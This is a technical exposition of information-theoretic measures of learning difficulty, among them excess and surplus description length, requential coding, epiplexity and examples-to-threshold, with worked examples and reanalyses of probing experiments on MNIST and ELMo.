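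Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as converging to SDL with unlimited data, provided the final loss approaches $L^*$. Their proof establishes this only for the average per example. Dividing the equation above by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\text{EDL} - \text{SDL}}{n} = L^* - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

which does approach zero. But suppose the final loss exceeds $L^*$ by $1/\sqrt{n}$ nats, a rate that the paper itself gives for some simple classes of models. At $n = 10{,}000$, the per-example gap is 0.01 nats and the total gap is 100 nats, or about 144 bits. At a million examples, the per-example gap falls to 0.001 nats but the total gap grows to 1,000 nats.

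If the whole loss-data curve follows this rate, the excess losses add up to an SDL of about $2\sqrt{n}$ nats. At 10,000 examples, SDL is about 200 nats and EDL about 100, and EDL stays at roughly half of SDL as the number of examples grows. The totals converge only if the excess loss falls faster than $1/n$. SDL can therefore grow without limit when its target is exactly $L^*$, even though it no longer includes any noise. With a target 0.1 nats above $L^*$, SDL stays finite because the curve reaches the target after 100 examples.

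### When EDL can be negative

EDL would be a strange measure of learning if it were usually negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is at least zero if training is "population-monotonic". This means that no update raises the expected loss on new examples, averaged over the randomness in the update:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_j) \mid \theta_{j-1}] \le L(\theta_{j-1}).$$

The proof writes the expected EDL as a sum of differences between each earlier model's loss and the final model's loss:

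$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_{i-1}) - L(\theta^*)\big].$$

If no update increases the expected loss, the final model is at least as good as every earlier one, so no term is negative. Expected EDL is also non-negative even if the loss temporarily rises, as long as the final loss is no higher than the average during training.

The assumption can fail when the learning rate is so large that the loss oscillates, or when training continues past the point where held-out loss is lowest. Overtraining is a particular risk in fine-tuning, which often repeats a small dataset. Suppose the film review model trains on its eight labels until it becomes overconfident, and its test loss rises to 0.7 bits. EDL is then 5.1 − 5.6 = −0.5 bits. A slightly negative value in one run can come from sampling error, but a large negative value that recurs across runs suggests that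 training has made the model worse at predicting new examples, or that the test examples come from a different distribution.

The same sum shows how EDL relates to the total improvement. If $\bar L$ is the average expected loss of the models that encode the labels, then

$$L(\theta_0) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta^*)] = \big(L(\theta_0) - \bar L\big) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}]}{n}.$$

Under the paper's assumption, the term in brackets in this equation can't be negative, so EDL per example is at most the total improvement in expected loss. The paper instead calls EDL an upper bound on that improvement. On the curve above, the loss falls by 0.8 bits over 1,000 examples, while EDL per example is 0.17 bits. A learner that made the same improvement after 10 examples would have an even smaller EDL. EDL can be small when the improvement is large because it measures how many bits the improvement took.

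### Random labels

Donoway and colleagues use random labels to check that EDL ignores noise. If each label is equally likely to be any of $k$ classes and doesn't depend on the input, the best possible loss is $\log_2 k$ bits. A learner that predicts a uniform distribution for each of $n$ examples has a codelength of $n \log_2 k$ and a test loss of $\log_2 k$, so its EDL is zero. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar result for an earlier measure of generalizable information. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, that measure stayed close to zero for every training set size, even though the network could reach high accuracy on its training labels.

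The paper states the result for random labels in general, but its proof gives an EDL of exactly zero only for a learner whose predictions stay uniform. Fine-tuning on coin-toss labels can make a model increasingly confident. If its average loss is 1.1 bits during the first epoch and its final test loss is 1.5 bits, its EDL on 1,000 labels is −400 bits. The proof rules out negative values by assuming monotonic training, but this model's training is not monotonic.

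EDL can also be positive. Suppose a pretrained model starts by giving probability 0.9 to one of two answers, but coin tosses decide which answer is correct. Its average loss is about 1.74 bits per example. If it keeps making these predictions for 100 examples and then switches to giving each answer probability 1/2, its EDL is about 74 bits. The model has learned that its confidence was unjustified, but it hasn't learned to predict any answer from its input. Donoway and colleagues suggest that a substantially positive EDL proves the data contains learnable structure. For a pretrained model, that structure may be only the overall frequency of the answers.

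### Why near-zero EDL is ambiguous

An EDL near zero can mean that the labels are random, that the model already has the behavior and has nothing left to learn, or that the model failed to acquire a behavior that another learner could pick up from the same examples. The table compares these cases for 1,000 yes-or-no labels, with invented losses that stay constant throughout training. All figures are in bits.

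| Case | Lowest possible loss | Final test loss | Codelength | EDL | SDL from lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior already known | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random labels | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior not acquired | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |

Researchers therefore need to report final performance with EDL. A low test loss shows that the model can already do the task, whereas a loss of 1 bit shows that it does no better than guessing. Final performance can't distinguish random labels from a behavior the model failed to learn, because every measured quantity is the same in both cases. SDL can distinguish them only if the researcher knows the lowest possible loss, which in practice means knowing how the labels were produced or finding another learner that predicts them better.

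The same ambiguity affects comparisons between behaviors. If a model masters one behavior with an EDL of 170 bits and makes almost no progress on another, the second may have the smaller EDL without being simpler. SDL with a common target avoids this problem by giving only a lower bound for the behavior the model has not learned.

### How much one label can reveal

A single example sometimes seems to teach a pretrained model a lot. Donoway and colleagues explain this with a learner that considers $m$ equally plausible rules and sees one label that rules out all but one of them. They argue that this label provides $\log_2 m$ bits of information about the rule, even if the label is only a yes or a no.

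Suppose there are 1,024 rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1024. If the label is "yes", encoding it takes 10 bits, and the label identifies the rule. If the rule has no noise, the test loss is then zero, so the EDL of this single example is 10 bits.

Such labels are rare, though. With probability 1023/1024, the answer is "no", which takes about 0.0014 bits to encode and excludes only one rule. On average, the label provides about 0.011 bits. The paper goes further and claims that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be as large as $\log_2 m$ even when the label's entropy is small. Mutual information is an average over all possible labels. If $Y$ is the label and $h$ is the rule, it equals

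$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h) \le H(Y).$$

The inequality holds because entropy can't be negative. A yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so on average it can't provide more than 1 bit about the rule.

The paper's Proposition 5.2 doesn't support the larger claim either. In the proposition, a label adds $\log |\mathcal{Y}|$ bits to EDL and improves generalization by $\log m$ bits if two conditions hold, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels. The first condition is that exactly one rule predicts the observed label. The second is that the $m$ rules are divided equally among the possible labels, so $m/|\mathcal{Y}|$ rules predict each one. Together, these conditions imply that $m = |\mathcal{Y}|$, so the two quantities are equal, and for a yes-or-no label both are 1 bit.

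Without the equal-numbers condition, the proposition is that one example can add at most the smaller of $\log |\mathcal{Y}|$ and $\log m$ bits to EDL. This limit holds for the average, but the rare "yes" above exceeds it, adding 10 bits when $\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|$ is 1.

A few examples can still be enough for a pretrained model. Picking one of eight behaviors the model already has takes 3 bits, which three well-chosen yes-or-no labels can provide. Picking one of 1,024 takes 10 bits. For a learner that averages the predictions of $m$ equally plausible, noise-free rules, the total codelength never exceeds $\log_2 m$ bits if one of the rules is correct, because that rule alone contributes $1/m$ to the probability of the full sequence of labels. Longer outputs can provide more bits per example. If each of 1,024 behaviors would produce a different paragraph in response to the same question, one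 example is enough to identify the right behavior, and the 10 bits required are well within the entropy of a paragraph.

### Epiplexity

EDL and SDL depend on a particular learner. Finzi and colleagues instead ask how much structure an observer with a limited amount of computation can extract from data. They call this quantity epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Their definition adds a time limit to the two-part code. For a random dataset $X$ and a time limit $T$, let

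$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big] \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains the programs that can compute probabilities and draw samples within the limit, and $|P|$ is a program's length in bits. The epiplexity of $X$ is $|P^*|$, the length of the best program. The time-bounded entropy is $\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P^*(X)]$, the expected number of bits needed for the data given that program. The first is learnable structure and the second is everything that looks like noise to this observer.

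For coin tosses, a very short program that assigns equal probabilities is optimal, so almost all the information is entropy. The time limit matters for pseudorandom labels, which have low Kolmogorov complexity even though they look like coin tosses to a neural network. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time.

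Experiments with cellular automata illustrate the difference. In these simple systems, a row of black and white cells changes step by step. One of 256 fixed rules sets each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors, so specifying the rule takes only 8 bits. Language models were trained to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models quickly learned to predict, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. The models could not predict the outputs of rule 30 at all, so entropy was high but there was no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules have equally short descriptions, but learning to predict their outputs is a very different task for each.

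For a behavior, the relevant form is conditional epiplexity, which counts only the program needed to predict outputs from inputs. The definition also lets the program use a fixed string, such as a pretrained model, without counting the string's length. Finzi and colleagues mention this as a way to find which additional data would most help an existing language model, but they don't focus on it.

No one can search all programs within a time limit, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One method subtracts the final model's loss from the prequential codelength, as described above, then chooses the model size, amount of training data and learning rate that give the shortest total description for a given compute budget. This search makes the estimate depend less on an arbitrary choice of learner. But a behavior still has no single fixed epiplexity, because epiplexity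 typically increases with both compute budget and dataset size. With more data to predict, a longer program can save more bits than it adds by capturing finer patterns.

### Requential coding

Finzi and colleagues also use requential coding, which avoids the subtraction. Qiu and colleagues give the full method. Prequential coding takes many bits for noisy data because Alice has to send the exact labels. But a different random sample from the same distribution would usually train Bob's model just as well, and Alice can send some random sample in far fewer bits than a specific one.

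The method uses two models. Alice and Bob share a student, which is the model that Bob will receive. Alice also has a teacher, typically a second copy that trains on the real data. At each step:

1. Alice and Bob use the same random seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate samples from the student.
2. Alice accepts one candidate, using a rule that makes the accepted sample follow the teacher's distribution.
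3. She sends its number, and Bob looks up the candidate.
4. Both train the student on it.

Bob never needs the teacher or the real data. If $Q_t$ and $P_t$ are the teacher's and student's distributions at step $t$, the number takes about $\text{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$ bits to send, so Alice uses bits only where the two models differ. If both give "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each, the divergence is zero and Alice can always accept the first candidate, whereas sending an exact label would take 1 bit. If the teacher gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and the student still gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 0.53 bits.

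The expected length of the whole message is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big[\text{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t) + 2\log_2\big(1 + \text{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)\big) + \kappa\Big],$$

where $T$ is now the number of training steps and $\kappa$ is less than 5.21 bits. The additional terms would dominate if Alice sent one yes-or-no label at a time. They become negligible when each sample is a large batch, and for language models a batch often contains a million tokens or more. On a graph, the codelength is then roughly the area between the student's and the teacher's loss curves.

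Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code, and its total was below 4 bits per parameter. The prequential code was longer than the uncompressed parameters at 32 bits each. Subtracting the final model's loss reduced the prequential codelength, but it remained well above the requential one.

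Another experiment compared random strings, repeating strings, images and text, using 5 billion tokens of each. The requential code was short for random and repeating strings, longer for images and longest for text. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because noise made up most of each total.

The subtraction method may still be good enough for ranking datasets. Finzi and colleagues found that its estimates were typically several times larger than those from requential coding, but the two sets of estimates correlated well, especially among datasets of the same kind. They recommend subtraction for rough comparisons because it needs only an ordinary loss curve, while requential coding is typically 2 to 10 times slower. That slowdown assumes the researcher only calculates the codelength. Actually sending the message could require Alice to generate about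 $2^{\text{KL}}$ candidates at each step, which quickly becomes impossible for large batches.

The requential code describes the student, which may differ from the model that trained on the real data. Its length depends on the choice of teacher and never decreases when the student forgets something it learned earlier. For a fine-tuned behavior, Alice and Bob could start with a pretrained model as the student and let the teacher train on the real examples. With only a few hundred short labels, though, the fixed overhead of up to 5.21 bits per message could easily exceed the bits needed to describe the behavior, unless Alice sent the labels in a few large batches.

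## Codelength compared with the number of examples needed

A simpler way to measure how hard a behavior is for a learner is to count its examples to threshold. When the threshold is a loss $\varepsilon$, Whitney and colleagues call this number the $\varepsilon$ sample complexity:

$$N_\varepsilon = \min\{n : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_n)] \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the parameters after training on $n$ examples. The expectation averages over random training sets, so one lucky draw doesn't lower the count. If the model already meets the threshold before training, $N_\varepsilon$ is zero.

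The number of examples needed and the prequential codelength can rank two behaviors in opposite orders. The two measures are related, because a learner that needs few examples also soon stops making predictions that add many bits to the codelength. Voita and Titov interpret the codelength as partly a measure of how much data a probe needs to reach high quality.

### Slices and areas on one curve

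Whitney and colleagues compare the measures by locating each one on the loss-data curve. The table gives this comparison for the curve from the previous sections, where the loss is 1 bit per example for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 300 and 0.2 bits after that.

| Measure | Place on the curve | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss or accuracy at a fixed $n$ | Vertical slice at $n$ | 0.5 bits at $n = 300$ |
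| Loss with unlimited data | Height at the far right | 0.2 bits |
| Prequential codelength | Area under the curve up to $n$ | 370 bits at $n = 1{,}000$ |
| Examples to threshold | Horizontal slice at $\varepsilon$ | 400 examples for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
| Surplus description length (SDL) | Area between the curve and the line at $\varepsilon$ | 170 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |

To report held-out loss or codelength, a researcher must choose a dataset size. Examples to threshold and SDL require a target loss instead, and they stop changing once the dataset is large enough to reach it. Whitney and colleagues argue that a researcher who chooses a dataset size also tacitly chooses which predictor to measure. On this curve, the predictor at $n = 300$ has a loss of 0.5 bits, whether or not that is low enough for the researcher's purpose.

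The loss with unlimited data corresponds to mutual information, which some researchers use to judge how much information a model's internal representations contain about a label. Mutual information does not measure how hard the label is to learn from those representations. For example, Whitney and colleagues note that an intercepted, encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plan even if breaking the encryption is practically impossible.

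### How the count and the area are related

Suppose the curve never rises, and let $L_0$ be the loss before training. Each of the first $N_\varepsilon$ examples then adds a positive amount to SDL, and every later example adds nothing. No example can add more than $L_0 - \varepsilon$, so

$$\text{SDL}_\varepsilon \le N_\varepsilon (L_0 - \varepsilon), \qquad N_\varepsilon \ge \frac{\text{SDL}_\varepsilon}{L_0 - \varepsilon}.$$

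On the curve above, the bound gives $170/0.8 = 212.5$, so the learner needs at least 213 examples. It actually needs 400. The bound is exact only if the loss stays at $L_0$ until it drops to the threshold in a single step.

There is also an exact relationship. Cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, each as long as the number of examples needed to reach that height, gives

$$\text{SDL}_\varepsilon = \int_\varepsilon^{L_0} N_u \, du.$$

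Here the learner needs 400 examples for any target from 0.2 up to 0.5 bits, and 100 for any target from 0.5 up to 1 bit. The integral is $400 \times 0.3 + 100 \times 0.5 = 170$ bits. Dividing by $L_0 - \varepsilon$ gives 212.5, the average number of examples needed to reach a target between $\varepsilon$ and $L_0$. Unlike a count of the examples needed for one target, SDL therefore depends on when the learner reaches every target in that range.

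A small SDL doesn't guarantee a small count. If the loss stays at 0.201 bits for 100,000 examples before reaching the target of 0.2, those examples add 100,000 to the count but only 100 bits to SDL. SDL does limit the count for a looser target $\varepsilon' > \varepsilon$. Each of the first $N_{\varepsilon'}$ examples adds more than $\varepsilon' - \varepsilon$ to SDL, so $N_{\varepsilon'}$ is at most $\text{SDL}_\varepsilon/(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$.

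The number of examples needed is also more sensitive than SDL to the exact target loss. On the previous section's curve, where the loss after $n$ examples is $1/\sqrt{n}$ nats above its lowest possible value, the learner gets within 0.1 nats of that value after 100 examples and within 0.05 nats after 400. Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples but only roughly doubles SDL. For the same reason, small errors in the measured loss affect the number of examples more than they affect SDL.

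### Two behaviors that change places

Suppose a model learns two behaviors, and the target loss is 0.1 bits per example for both. On behavior A, the model's loss is 1 bit per example for the first 100 examples and 0.1 bits after that. On behavior B, its loss is 5 bits per example for the first 30 examples and 0.1 bits after that.

| | Examples to threshold | SDL |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | 100 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
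| Behavior B | 30 | 30 × 4.9 = 147 bits |

Behavior A needs more than three times as many examples as B, but B takes more surplus bits. A could be a yes-or-no classification in which the model guesses until it finds the rule. B could be a choice among 32 kinds of reply that are equally likely at the start, so that each correct reply takes $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. Both rankings are correct. B is easier to teach for someone who has to collect the examples, but it takes more bits to transmit.

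The orders differ in this example because the starting losses differ, but they can also differ when the starting losses are the same. Suppose the loss on behavior C is 1 bit per example for the first 50 examples and 0.1 bits after that. The loss on behavior D is 1 bit for the first 10 examples, 0.2 bits for the next 190 and 0.1 bits after that. With a target loss of 0.1 bits, D needs 200 examples and C needs 50, but D's SDL is 28 bits and C's is 45. This is because the learner picks up most of D in the first 10 examples, then needs another 190 to remove the last tenth of a bit. If the target is 0.2 bits, D needs 10 examples and is simpler by both measures.

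### What the count leaves out

Counting examples treats a yes-or-no label and a 500-token answer as equal. If the initial loss is 0.5 bits per token, the answer takes 250 bits to encode, while a label with predicted probability 0.5 takes 1 bit. Twenty examples could therefore convey 20 bits about one behavior and 5,000 bits about another. Counting tokens instead helps only partly, because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Donoway and colleagues suggest dividing excess description length (EDL) by the number of output tokens to compare datasets with outputs of different lengths.

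The count also doesn't reflect how the learner progresses before it reaches the threshold. Two learners that reach the threshold after the same number of examples get the same count, even if one halves its loss after ten examples and the other makes no progress until the end.

Measuring in bits also lets us compare different ways of adapting a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues review three kinds of evidence that adapting a language model takes little information. One study found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Other researchers adapted models by training less than 1 percent as many parameters as the model contains, or by writing a good prompt. There is no obvious way to convert between examples, parameters and prompts, but each can be part of a program whose length is measured in bits.

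Codelength, unlike the number of examples, has a proven relationship to the information in the trained model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves a lower bound on the regret, which is the prequential codelength minus the final model's loss on the same labels. Apart from a correction that depends on how probable the labels are, the regret is at least a description length of the trained parameters, measured relative to the parameters that the training procedure tends to produce from the same inputs. No similar theorem converts 100 examples into an amount of information in the model, unless we also know how much each example contributed.

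### What the codelength leaves out

Because total codelength depends on dataset size, adding examples can change which of two behaviors has the shorter codelength. Suppose B's loss settles at 0.05 bits instead of 0.1. A has the shorter codelength up to 1,170 examples, and B does after that. With a fixed target of 0.1 bits, A's SDL is still 90 bits and B's is still 147 bits, however many examples follow.

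Computing a codelength also requires the model's probabilities, and some commercial services return only text. A researcher who can fine-tune a model through such a service can still check its answers and count the examples it needs to reach a target. The target can use any measure of success that normally improves with more data. Whitney and colleagues suggest a target such as 95 percent accuracy, and a grader's score would also work. A grader is useful for long answers because it can accept any good answer, while loss depends on the exact wording of the reference answer.

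An accuracy target and a loss target aren't interchangeable. A model that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 is 100 percent accurate on yes-or-no questions, but its loss is 0.74 bits. Another model may be certain and correct on 99 percent of questions but give the correct answer a probability of one in a million on the rest. This second model is less accurate but has a lower loss, about 0.2 bits.

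A researcher can combine the two approaches by using accuracy to decide when the learner has succeeded, then adding up the bits of the examples it needed to reach that point. Task complexity, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, is similar in that it is a length in bits but allows any score as the target.

### The parity argument

Whitney and colleagues use an artificial task to show that dataset size can change which of two representations looks better. Each input $x$ is a string of $d$ binary digits. The label is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where a fixed string $s$ of the same length has a 1, and 0 otherwise. If $s$ is 1011 and $x$ is 1101, the digits of $x$ in those positions are 1, 0 and 1, so the label is 0.

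One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is wrong with probability $\alpha$. A probe can use it immediately but will never be more than $1 - \alpha$ accurate. The other representation is the raw input. Each example then gives one equation about $s$, and the learner can do little better than guess until it has $d$ independent equations, when it can solve for $s$ and predict every label perfectly. The noisy copy therefore looks better than the raw input when $n$ is far below $d$ and worse when $n$ is far above it.

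Suppose $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. With the noisy copy, a probe given the error rate uses 0.47 bits per label, however much data it has. With the raw input, a label takes 0 bits if the earlier equations determine it and 1 bit otherwise, so the total is at most 100 bits. The raw input gives a lower held-out loss soon after 100 examples, but a shorter codelength only after about 213. Between those points, the two measures rank the representations differently on the same dataset. With a target loss of 0.1 bits, a probe on the noisy copy never reaches the target, while a probe on the raw input needs slightly more than 100 examples and about 90 surplus bits.

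The argument assumes a learner that can solve systems of equations. Parities over many positions are notoriously hard for neural networks to learn with the usual training methods, so an ordinary probe would probably need far more examples.

### The experiments on digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues also tested whether such reversals happen with real data. Their 2020 experiments used models that are small by current standards. In one, probes learned to recognize MNIST digits from three representations of the images: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and an eight-number code from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The target loss was 0.1 nats, the unit for all losses and lengths below.

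| | CIFAR-10 network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss, $n = 60$ | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Codelength, $n = 60$ | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Held-out loss, $n = 31{,}936$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Codelength, $n = 31{,}936$ | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| SDL | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| Examples to threshold | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

The autoencoder had the lowest loss and the shortest codelength with 60 examples, but the CIFAR-10 network had both with 31,936. No probe was close to the target after 60 examples, so for all three representations there were only lower bounds on SDL and the number of examples needed.

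On the larger dataset, codelength and the number of examples needed also rank the representations differently. The autoencoder had a slightly shorter codelength than the pixels, but the probe trained on pixels reached the target and the one trained on the autoencoder's output did not. The SDLs don't show which was better, because the autoencoder's SDL is known only as a lower bound, and that bound is below the pixels' SDL. If the autoencoder's loss had stayed at 0.13 nats, its SDL would have exceeded the pixels' after about 4,400 more examples.

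These results also show how loose the inequality can be. An untrained probe that gives all ten digits about the same probability has a loss of 2.3 nats. For the CIFAR-10 network, the inequality therefore requires only about 119 examples, while the actual count was 3,395. The probe's loss must have been only slightly above the target for most of those examples.

In the other experiment, probes learned to label words by part of speech from the internal representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The target was again 0.1 nats.

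| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss, $n = 461$ | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Codelength, $n = 461$ | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Held-out loss, $n = 474{,}838$ | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Codelength, $n = 474{,}838$ | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| SDL | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Examples to threshold | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

The layer with the shortest codelength can change with the number of examples. Layer 0, which represents each word without its context, had the shortest codelength with 461 examples. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest and layer 0 had by far the longest.

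The SDL figures in this table can only be approximate, because SDL is by definition at least the codelength minus $n\varepsilon$. This minimum is about 5,165 nats for layer 1, well above the reported 2,765, and about 17,985 nats for layer 2. The order of the layers is the same with either set of figures.

The counts are also rough, because Whitney and colleagues trained probes at a limited number of dataset sizes and reported the first size at which the loss was below the target. For MNIST, they used 20 sizes between 10 and 50,000, each about 1.57 times the one before. The pixel probe's count is 31,936, so it reached the target somewhere between about 20,400 and 31,936 examples. For parts of speech, they started with ten sizes, each about 3.6 times the one before, and added more around the point where the loss crossed the target. The counts for layers 1 and 2 differ by a factor of almost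 exactly two, which may just reflect the spacing of the sizes tested. If so, layer 2 could have needed only slightly more examples than layer 1.

The grid also affects SDL, because Whitney and colleagues calculated the area as if the loss stayed constant from each measured size to the next. These intervals get longer as the dataset grows. On the MNIST grid, the interval that ends at 31,936 covers about 11,500 examples, so overestimating the loss there by an average of 0.01 nats could add about 115 nats to SDL.

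### Choosing the target

For a practical system, the target can come from the design requirements. Whitney and colleagues describe a developer whose object detector needs to be right on 80 percent of video frames. The best representation for that developer is the one that reaches 80 percent with the fewest labels, even if another would do better with unlimited data.

Comparing behaviors requires a target low enough that the learner can't reach it with a different behavior. In the bird example from the first section, the background rule uses 0.5 extra bits per photograph and the anatomical rule uses 0.1. A target 0.6 bits above the noise floor only measures how hard the background rule is to learn. A target for the anatomical rule must be less than 0.5 bits above the floor. Marty and colleagues predict that learners move from simple shortcuts to more complex rules as the dataset grows, so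 a learner might well meet a loose target with the shortcut and a strict one with the intended rule.

Behaviors that differ only on rare inputs are harder to separate. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule which saves 1 bit on 2 percent of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.02 bits. Suppose the intended behavior and an alternative give different outputs only on the 2 percent of questions where a human judge is wrong. A learner could come within 0.1 bits of the noise floor without learning anything about those questions, so it makes sense to set a separate loss target for inputs where the behaviors differ.

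Some behaviors may also be unable to reach a common target loss because their noise floors differ. There are many good ways to write a 500-token answer, so its loss may never fall below 100 bits, while a yes-or-no label may have a floor near zero. With a good estimate of each floor, the researcher can set each target a fixed distance above it. The researcher still has to choose whether to measure that distance per answer or per token, because 1 bit per answer is far stricter than 1 bit per token for a long answer.

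Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a single performance level, so they report the program length needed to reach each of many levels. The same approach works here, because a ranking that holds for every reasonable target is much more convincing than one that depends on a target of exactly 0.1 bits.

### When the data run out

If the loss is still above the target after the last example, the researcher knows only that the number of examples needed is larger than the dataset and that SDL is at least the surplus so far. These lower bounds can still be enough to compare two behaviors. If one has an SDL of 170 bits and the other has already reached 200 without meeting the target, the first has the smaller SDL. If the other has reached only 90 bits, the comparison is undecided. The final loss is also worth reporting because it distinguishes a learner that stops 0.01 bits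 above the target from one that has learned nothing.

Random variation makes it harder to tell whether the learner has reached the target. In their appendix, Whitney and colleagues give an algorithm that treats an SDL estimate as complete only if the last measured loss is at most half the target. Their experiments used a looser rule. With a target of 0.1 nats, the final losses for the pixel probe (0.10) and ELMo's layers 1 and 2 (0.08 and 0.09) all exceed half the target, so the algorithm would report their SDLs as lower bounds.

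All of this assumes that more data doesn't make the learner worse. Whitney and colleagues expect this of any reasonable learning algorithm, but Viering and Loog (2021) explain in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that loss can rise with more data even when averaged over many training sets. Suppose the loss per example is 1 bit for the first 10 examples, 0.1 bits for the next 20, 0.6 bits for the next 40 and 0.1 bits after that. With a target of 0.1 bits, the number of examples needed is 10, but SDL is 29 bits, more than three times the 9 bits that the inequality would allow.

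In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) looked for such curves in a large collection of classification experiments on tables of data. On a curated set of 72 datasets, the error rate rose significantly with more data in about 11 percent of the curves, though up to 5 percentage points of that could be false positives. Simple neural networks were among the less reliable learners, with about 28 percent of their curves either rising significantly or failing to show steadily diminishing returns. Standardizing the inputs, so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one, largely fixed this. In *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, Mohr and van Rijn (2022) describe badly behaved curves as exceptions but add that they occur above all in deep learning. These figures don't show how often the problem affects fine-tuned language models, but they are a good reason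 to measure the loss at several sizes beyond the first crossing.

Extending an unfinished curve with a fitted formula is risky for the same reason. Yan and colleagues found that the typical error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger on curves that rose than on those that didn't.

### Which measure to use

The number of examples needed to reach a threshold is the better measure when labels are the main expense, or when the question is how few examples someone would need to unlock a hidden capability. It is also the practical choice when the model's probabilities are unavailable. Its main weakness matters less when the outputs are similar in length and the learner starts with a similar loss on each behavior.

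SDL is better for comparing how much information a learner needs for behaviors with different kinds of output, or for checking whether it learned most of a behavior early. Whitney and colleagues recommend it for research benchmarks in which the task, target and probe are fixed. The full codelength is appropriate for compressing a particular dataset, as Blier and Ollivier did. If a developer has a fixed dataset and will never get more data, held-out performance at that size may be all that matters.

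For a loss target, the count and SDL come from the same loss-data curve, so reporting both takes no extra training. If they rank two behaviors differently, the curve shows whether the cause is the starting loss, as with A and B, or a long stretch just above the target, as with C and D.

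## How the learner and the examples change the result

All the measures so far come from a loss-data curve, which changes with the starting model, the learning rate and the choice of examples. A codelength therefore describes a behavior only relative to a particular learner and set of examples. Donoway and colleagues point out that two training procedures generally give different values of excess description length (EDL) for the same dataset and starting model. They treat this as a real difference in how efficiently the procedures learn.

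*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) also treats the architecture and any data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) as part of the learner. The length of the program that implements the learner cancels out of a comparison between two behaviors that share a learner, but the paper recommends counting it when comparing very different learners. Otherwise someone could write the labels into the program and report a codelength of zero.

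### Four ways to adapt a model

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank adapters keep the original parameters fixed and add a small trainable correction to the model's weight matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter builds the correction from two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total. This restriction may prevent some early overfitting, but if the behavior needs a larger change than the adapter can make, the loss stays high and the codelength keeps growing.

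A third method freezes the model and trains only a new output layer, or head, on its internal representations. In the film review example, the first label took 2 bits because the starting model gave more probability to the opposite convention. A new head starts with no connection between a label's name and its meaning, so on average the two conventions take the same number of bits to learn.

In-context learning updates no parameters. The model predicts each output from a prompt that contains the earlier examples. Alice and Bob can use this as a prequential code by adding each label to the prompt once Bob has decoded it. Chlon and Huang (2026) note in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that a single pass over the examples gives every loss in the sum if they all fit in the context window, the maximum length of text the model can process at once.

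### In-context learning and gradient training

Elmoznino and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient training on three kinds of artificial task. For each kind, they first trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many tasks so that it could learn a new one from examples in its context. They also trained a small network from random parameters on the examples of a single task. Two kinds of task were fitting linear functions and fitting sums of sine waves. In the third, based on the game Mastermind, each input was a guess at a hidden eight-digit code, and the outputs were the number of digits correct in both value and position and the number correct in value alone.

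With few examples, the in-context learner had lower held-out error on all three tasks. With more examples, the network trained by gradient descent caught up, and on Mastermind it overtook the in-context learner. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that in-context learning underfits because it must process the examples in a single pass through the network, whereas gradient training can continue for as long as it helps.

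Part of the Transformer's early advantage comes from having already trained on many similar tasks. The other network had trained on none, so the experiment doesn't show how in-context learning compares with fine-tuning the same pretrained model. The errors on the two function-fitting tasks are squared errors, so only the Mastermind curves measure a codelength directly.

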